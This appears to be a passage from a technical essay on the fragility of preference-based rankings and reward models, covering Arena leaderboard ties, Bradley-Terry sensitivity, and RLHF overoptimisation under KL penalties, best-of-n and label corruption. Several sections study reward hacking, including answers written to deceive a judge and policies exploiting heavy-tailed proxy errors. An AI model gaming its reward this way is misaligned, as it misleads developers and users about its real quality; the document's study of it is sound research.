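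The site changed its display in a post that LMArena (2026) dates to 14 November 2025. Each model now has a raw rank, which is its place in the sorted list, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. As Arena defines them:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + number of models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

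Two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap. On the undated leaderboard, the first two models each have a spread of 1 to 3 and the third has a spread of 1 to 8, so any of the three could be first.

This rule is cautious. The second and third models have 1,522 ± 5 and 1,511 ± 6 points, so their intervals just touch at 1,517 and they count as tied. If the errors in the two scores are independent, though, the gap of 11 points is about 2.8 standard errors, which would be significant in a direct test. Some caution is reasonable when readers can use a table to compare hundreds of models.

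Some rankings have a clear leader. In an example using data released in July 2025, LMArena's *Arena-Rank* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,124 points, with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. The next model has 1,098 points. Its interval ends at 1,114, below the leader's, but overlaps those of the next four models.

LMArena points out that it has always reported intervals and shown the ties they imply. A reader who consulted them would not have been misled by the near-tie that the audit found. But the intervals assume that votes are independent draws from one population, and Huang and colleagues note that the same or similar people may judge many prompts. The intervals also leave out the effect of decisions about which votes to count. In July 2025, LMArena tightened its rules on repeated prompts, and the new filter discards about 10% of all votes. This is about 3,000 times the share whose removal reversed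 first place in the audit, though the filter is not designed to lower any particular model's rank. An overhaul of the filters in January 2026 changed the rankings only slightly, but scores based on few votes changed more.

Arena must also choose how to treat ties. A version of its leaderboard that leaves out tied votes uses about a quarter fewer votes and gives the leader 1,550 points instead of 1,526. The first eight entries are in the same order, judging by their developers and prices. A decision that affects many votes can therefore leave the order at the top unchanged, even though deleting two well-chosen votes can change it.

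### One score for different users

Even exact scores would hide disagreements among voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, ten equal groups have more varied tastes, but 60% of users still prefer the alphabetically earlier model in every pair. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same ranking for both populations.

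Suppose each user tries the top three models. In the second population, everyone's favourite is among them. In the first, 40% of users would try the three models they like least. More votes would not reveal the difference, because the two populations give the same result in every pairwise comparison.

The ranking model does not fit either population well. If a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, it predicts that a beats c 69% of the time, but the actual figure is 60%. The fitted scores are a compromise between predictions that cannot all be right. A small standard error on a language model's overall score is little reassurance to a user whose tastes differ from the majority's.

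### Preferences close to certainty

The Bradley-Terry model can predict contests on which nobody has voted. If A has met C, and C has met B, it multiplies the odds:

odds of A over B = odds of A over C × odds of C over B

Suppose A beats C with probability 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, and C beats B with probability 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99. A's odds against B are the product of these odds, which is 1, so A and B are even. If A beats C with probability 0.98 instead, the odds fall to 49 to 1, the product falls to 49/99, and A's chance of beating B drops from 0.5 to 0.33.

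Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, derive how fast the prediction changes. Write p for the probability that A beats C and q for the probability that C beats B. The rate of change with respect to p is

q(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq − 1)²

At p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, a small change in p produces a change about 25 times as large in A's predicted chance against B. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, the two changes are about equal. The ratio between them has no upper limit as the probabilities approach 0 and 1. Xu and Kankanhalli prove this for any smooth model in which the probability of winning rises from 0 to 1 with the difference in scores.

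Low curvature again causes the sensitivity. Each vote adds curvature p(1 − p) to the loss in the direction of the two models' score difference, where p is the probability that one model beats the other. A vote adds 0.25 in an even contest but only 0.0099 in a contest at 99 to 1. On the chess rating scale, a rise in win probability from 0.50 to 0.51 corresponds to 7 points, while a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 corresponds to 122.

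Suppose A wins 990 of 1,000 contests with C, and C wins 10 of 1,000 with B. Deleting five of A's ten losses, out of 2,000 votes, moves A's fitted odds against B from even to two to one. Direct votes between A and B largely remove this sensitivity. If A and B have also split 1,000 votes equally, then even reducing A's wins against C from 990 to 980 lowers its fitted chance against B by only about half a percentage point. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that their result matters for Chatbot Arena. It should matter most for models that have met few close rivals, and much less for leaders that often meet one another.

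Research on preference models describes a trade-off between representing near-certain preferences accurately and keeping other predictions stable. One remedy is to ask people to rank three or more options. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to such rankings, is sensitive over a smaller range of probabilities, but longer rankings cost more to collect.

Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model they trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The data contained invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples that compared them, and the share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. No example compared the first with the third. The trained model's preferences moved from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes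 in the data. Some of the large shifts fell outside the range that the theory predicts. They tentatively attribute this to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

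## Optimising a reward learned from preferences

Developers also use the Bradley-Terry model to train language models, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a neural network, called a reward model, to people's choices between pairs of responses, so that it can score any response to a prompt. They then train a language model to give responses that score highly.

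A change in the preference data therefore affects two optimisations. It changes the fitted reward model, which is then the objective for training the language model. A leaderboard reader can ignore a lead of 0.3 points, but every difference in score affects training, and the developer's settings determine how strongly.

### From a few votes to a different policy

A policy π gives the probability π(y) of each response y to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy π₀, usually the language model as it was before this stage, and a penalty keeps the new policy close to it. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and its unit is the nat. With reward r and penalty b, training aims to maximise

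(average of r under π) − b × KL(π, π₀)

To find the best policy, define

π_b(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = b log(π_b(y)/π₀(y)) + b log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into

b log Z − b × KL(π, π_b)

Only the last term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π_b.

Now add a small change εd(y) to the reward of each response. Differentiating the formula shows that the probability of y changes at the rate π_b(y) × (d(y) − average of d)/b. Let G(y) be the true reward, meaning how good the response really is. Multiplying by G(y) and adding up over responses gives

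change in average true reward ≈ ε × (covariance of d and G under π_b) / b

Adding the same amount to every response's score does not change the optimal policy. A change to the reward does harm when it raises the scores of responses that are worse than average. To first order, the best value of the objective changes by ε times the average of d, whatever b is. The penalty therefore has the same effect as the curvature in earlier sections. When it is small, the policy can move a long way while the best value of the objective hardly changes.

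Suppose two responses are equally likely under π₀ and 100 people compare them. If 50 people prefer each response, the fitted rewards are equal. Deleting five votes for one response leaves 50 against 45, which gives the other a lead of log(50/45), or about 0.1. The table shows the effect of a lead of exactly 0.1.

| | b = 1 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favoured response | 0.525 | 0.731 |
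| Probability by the covariance formula | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| Rise in the optimised objective | 0.051 | 0.062 |
| Change in true reward if the favoured response is worth 1 less | −0.025 | −0.231 |

The objective rises by about the same amount in both columns, but the damage is nine times as large with the weaker penalty. At b = 0.01, the favoured response would have a probability of 0.99995.

When the reward model is a neural network, deleting one preference changes the scores of many responses at once. To first order, the inverse-Hessian formula gives the change in the model's weights, and multiplying that change by the gradient of a response's score with respect to the weights gives d(y). The effect on the policy therefore contains both the inverse curvature of the reward model's loss and 1/b, so the effects of a flat direction in that loss and a weak penalty on the policy multiply.

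*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact version for changes that are not small. The gain in true reward over the reference policy equals the covariance, under π₀, between G and the ratio of e^(r/b) to its average. A developer who can measure G on samples from the reference policy can therefore estimate the effect of a reward model before training. The estimate is for the ideal policy π_b. In the paper's experiments, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained substantially less reward than the ideal for the same divergence.

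### A small average error can do great harm

Suppose a reward model is exact except for one response in 1,000, which it scores 10 points too high. That response is slightly worse than the others, which are all equally good. The model's average error is only 0.01, but training at b = 1 multiplies the response's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the policy then gives it 96% of the time. A preference dataset would rarely contain the response, so the reward model would do very well on held-out preferences. Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that low reward error does not ensure low regret, which is the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one.

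The location of a reward model's errors matters more than their average size. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares reward models that misjudge different parts of the quality range. If a model misjudges the highest-reward responses, the policy can look acceptable at a small divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows. A reward model that ranks the best responses correctly is sufficient for training, even if it misorders the worst ones.

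### Goal plus error

To see how the damage depends on the error's distribution, write the reward as r = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between measure and goal. For responses drawn from the reference policy, let G and ξ be independent normal variables with mean zero and variances v and w. Among responses with score t,

expected true reward = t × v/(v + w)

expected shortfall = t × w/(v + w)

With equal variances, a response that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. Higher scores overstate the true reward by more on average, but the expected true reward also rises, so choosing higher scores still helps.

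KL-penalised training has the same property. Because e^(r/b) is the product of e^(G/b) and e^(ξ/b), training shifts the goal and the error separately. The average of G rises by v/b, as it would with a perfect reward and the same penalty, but the error increases the divergence from v/(2b²) to (v + w)/(2b²). At a fixed divergence, an error with the same variance as the goal reduces the gain to 71% of what a perfect reward would achieve.

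Heavy-tailed errors have a different effect. Suppose G is again normal with variance 1, but the error exceeds any value s above 1 with probability 1/s³, which gives it a variance of 0.75. The table shows the average true reward of the highest-scoring responses under this error and under a normal error of the same variance. The correlation between score and goal is 0.76 in both columns.

| Share of responses kept | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
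|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 in a million | 3.7 | 0.03 |

Almost every response with a score above 10 has an extreme error and an ordinary true reward, because the error exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws, while a normally distributed true reward exceeds 9 only about once in 10¹⁹. Mild selection does not reveal this, because the two columns start at the same value.

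A KL penalty does not prevent the failure. With the same heavy-tailed error, a policy could behave as before 99.9% of the time and otherwise give responses whose error exceeds a million. This would raise the average score by about 1,500 at a divergence of only 0.034 nats, and leave the average true reward unchanged. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* reports an earlier proof that such policies always exist when the reward is heavy-tailed. Real reward models have bounded outputs on any finite set of responses, so the theorem describes a tendency, and how heavy their tails are in practice has to be measured.

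El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for how selective one can be before score and goal become negatively correlated among the remaining candidates. It assumes that the goal has a limited range and the error follows a power law. With an overall correlation of 0.9, one should keep about half the candidates, and with 0.99, at least 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from an approximation for small errors, so the figure for 0.9 is very rough.

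### When the error depends on the goal

These calculations assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is hard to defend for a reward model. A model that has learned to favour long answers overrates padded ones in particular. If an answer is written to deceive a judge, the deception may both make it bad and raise its score. In such cases the error carries information about the goal, so it is misleading to call it noise.

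Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. For normal variables with covariance c, they show that the expected goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (v + c)/(v + w + 2c)

The result assumes that the goal varies more than the error (v > w). This guarantees that v + c is positive, so the goal grows with the threshold whatever the covariance. With v = 1 and w = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.8 under independence, 1.33 at c = −0.4 and 0.68 at c = 0.4. The negative covariance raises the multiplier because good candidates tend to have negative errors, so they must be even better to reach the threshold.

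Without that condition, a proxy can be unsafe even when the variables are normal and so have thin tails, because its errors can be large and favour bad candidates. For example, if v = 1, w = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so candidates with higher scores are worse on average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also study a heavy-tailed case in which bad candidates tend to have larger errors. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a minimum of 0. If the errors were independent of the goal, strong selection would return the expected goal to its mean of 1, but here it drives the expected goal towards 0, which is worse than not optimising at all.

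They compare lighter and heavier error tails at the same threshold and find that the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. The apparent conflict with the usual warning about heavy tails arises because fewer candidates pass a given threshold when the tail is lighter. In their example, the expected goal roughly equals the share of candidates that pass, so keeping one candidate in 100 lowers it to about 0.01 for either tail. They leave open what happens when goal and error are dependent and both have heavy tails.

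### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is to sample n responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n, requires no training, and OpenAI describes it as competitive with reinforcement learning in some settings. For WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, choosing the best of 64 responses worked better than using the reinforcement learning model.

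If no two responses tie, the divergence from the reference policy depends only on n. Let u be a response's rank under the reference policy, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The best of n ranks has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹). The average of log u under this density is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This equals 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples. With ties the formula is an upper limit, as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes when it uses the formula to compare reward models at equal optimisation pressure. With only two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

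Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. With the two tied responses from the earlier example, best-of-2 returns the favoured one 75% of the time whether its lead is 0.1 or one millionth. Halving every score has no effect on best-of-n, but in KL-penalised training it is equivalent to doubling b.

### Curves that rise and fall

Measuring overoptimisation requires a true reward for comparison. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and fitted smaller proxies to its preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold reward in their experiments at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined beyond some point. In the settings that OpenAI had studied, such as summarising text, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence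 of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

In the normal model above, the gain is proportional to 1/b and the divergence to 1/b², so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their exact formula disproves this relation. The formula shows that the relation is not a general law, but it gives the same result when rewards are normal.

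*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small constructed example in which the proxy overrates two low-quality outputs that are initially rare. The true reward is 0.309 under the reference policy. As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises to about 0.666 and then drops to 0.398 at b = 0.05. At that point the policy is still better than the reference, but it keeps only a quarter of the possible gain.

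Aouad and colleagues studied how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from Arena. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these preferences. They then used each reward model to choose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

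This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), plus a constant, where M is the number of preferences. For the smallest reward model, this fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The √(log M) and log M fits are too close to tell apart at that size, and log M fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. Either way, returns diminish fast. Going from 600 preferences to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4, and the final doubling adds less than 3%.

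Their theory explains the slow growth by treating responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. A divergence of K nats also limits the gain to σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so a developer should let the divergence grow only as fast as log M. A larger divergence makes overoptimisation likely, and a smaller one doesn't make full use of the data.

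The experiment uses 300 preferences per prompt, so 600 preferences cover only two prompts, and some of the improvement from more data may come from a greater variety of prompts. The peaks are also optimistic, because finding them requires the gold reward. The experiment changes the amount of data but not which preferences a sample of a given size contains, so it does not show whether two samples of 10,000 preferences would lead to similar policies.

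### Flipping and deleting preferences

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) took 160,800 pairs of responses from the public HH-RLHF dataset, swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" on a random 10% to 50% of the pairs, and refitted two kinds of reward model with several seeds each. Such labelling errors are plausible. In a related test, Wu presented 50 annotators with the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to notice the switch in 91% of 200 trials.

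Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences by only 0.9 percentage points but reversed 11% of the model's individual preferences. As with the two classifiers, average performance reflected little of the change. A test across seeds showed that the difference was more than seed noise.

With enough data, flipping a random share s of the labels shrinks the margins between responses without reversing their order, as long as s is below one half. After the flips, a response that people prefer with probability p wins with probability p(1 − 2s) + s, which is above one half whenever p is. The average margin halved when 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Smaller margins alone need not harm the policy, because a developer can compensate by lowering b.

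Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, about twice as many as flipping a random 30%.

Wu then used the reward models trained on randomly flipped labels for best-of-n selection, with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The more labels he had flipped, the less selection improved the responses, and with 50% flipped it did no better than picking at random. Yet the scores from every corrupted reward model rose as n increased. Wu judged the responses with the reward model fitted to the original labels, so these results measure departure from that model, not from human preferences. On a public benchmark, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) likewise found that a reward model's accuracy fell only from 0.843 to 0.757 when half of its training labels were random.

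*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the full sequence of deleting preferences, refitting the reward model and training a policy. The researchers sorted preferences by how the loss on each one behaved during training, fitted reward models to half-size subsets, and trained a policy with PPO against each reward model. GPT-4 compared the responses with reference answers, and the table gives the share of wins and losses, leaving out ties.

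| Preferences used for the reward model | Helpfulness, win / lose | Harmlessness, win / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Subset with low loss | 41% / 22% | 64% / 18% |
| Full dataset | 32% / 25% | 40% / 21% |
| Subset with high loss | 20% / 30% | 34% / 20% |
| Subset with fluctuating loss | 25% / 47% | 23% / 18% |

Deleting half of the preferences can thus make the policy clearly better or clearly worse, depending on which half is deleted. The comparison does not include deleting a random half, so it does not separate the effect of which preferences were deleted from the effect of having less data. It is also little evidence of what happens when only 1% are deleted.

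Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the preferences in one step, without a separate reward model. In the same paper, flipping a random 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate, with ties counting half, from 86.0% to 83.5% on helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% on harmlessness. But *RLTHF* (2025) reports that DPO produced better policies after 20% to 25% of the labels in two datasets were reversed because a model judged them wrong. The number of changed labels is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the policy.

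A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that removes a few highly influential preferences, refits the reward model, trains a policy against it and measures the true reward. Researchers already have tools for estimating which preferences influence the reward model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) scores preferences by their effect on a reward model's validation loss, and *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses similar scores to filter out noisy ones. Both concern the reward model's loss, but a preference with little effect on that loss could still raise the score of a rare response, which policy training would then make common. An experiment could use the same random-deletion control as for other networks, with several seeds for both the reward model and the policy.

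### Ensembles of reward models

Part of a reward model's error comes from its random seed. Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that reward models that differ only in seed can disagree. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for a single answer about the creators of Superman varied widely. Some of that variation is harmless, because only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt affect the policy.

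An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores. If each has an error variance of w and the errors of any two have correlation c, the average of k models has an error variance of

w × (c + (1 − c)/k)

With c = 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with averaging, the policy's reward approaches the ideal level at a rate of 1/√k, but this requires the errors to cancel. As with other networks, averaging models trained with different seeds does not remove the errors that come from their shared data. Fitting each model to a different resample of the preferences would at least reveal how sensitive the models are to the data.

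A developer can be cautious where the models disagree, rather than average their estimates. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues with three possible responses, the worst response has the highest estimated reward, and that estimate is also the least certain. Ordinary optimisation gives a policy worse than the starting one in 39% of simulated cases, compared with 0.15% for optimisation that allows for the uncertainty.

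They then trained 80 GPT-2 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a penalty that grows with the variance across ten reward models. When a separate reward model, treated as the truth, scored the policies, the penalised ones varied less. This does not show that they scored higher on average, and some of the reduction in variance may reflect weaker optimisation. The theorem that supports the method allows the penalised policy to move no further from the reference policy than the ordinary one.

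*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which conservative ways of combining reward models substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly with noisy labels. Eisenstein and colleagues were more guarded, stating in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. Both results are consistent with the variance formula, since ensembles remove only the errors their members do not share.

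### Stronger penalties and early stopping

Doubling b halves the first-order effect of a reward error, but also halves the gain in the normal model. A stronger penalty is therefore worthwhile mainly when the proxy is least accurate far from the reference policy. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, where the overrated outputs were rare, the best penalty raised true reward by 0.36 over the reference, compared with 0.09 for the weakest penalty quoted.

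The same paper includes a proxy that overrates an already common output. Optimising this proxy cut the true reward from 0.309 to about 0.042, even with the optimiser confined to a limited family of policies, while the proxy reward reached 0.870. A penalty on divergence offers little protection here, because the policy hardly has to change to reach the bad output.

Early stopping also limits how far the policy moves. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can help, although its rewards come from written grading criteria and not from learned preferences. In a test on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. Stopping at the peak would have avoided that loss of about 3 points, and a loss of 22 points on science questions within the same number of steps.

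The proxy rose throughout, so it could not have shown when to stop. A developer needs to measure the true reward during training, as *Rent-Seeking Language Models* does by monitoring the gold reward on 10% of training samples. When people do the checking, each measurement is expensive and noisy, and picking the checkpoint with the highest measured reward tends to overestimate how good it is. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the one that looks best will appear, on average, about 1.5 standard errors better than it is.
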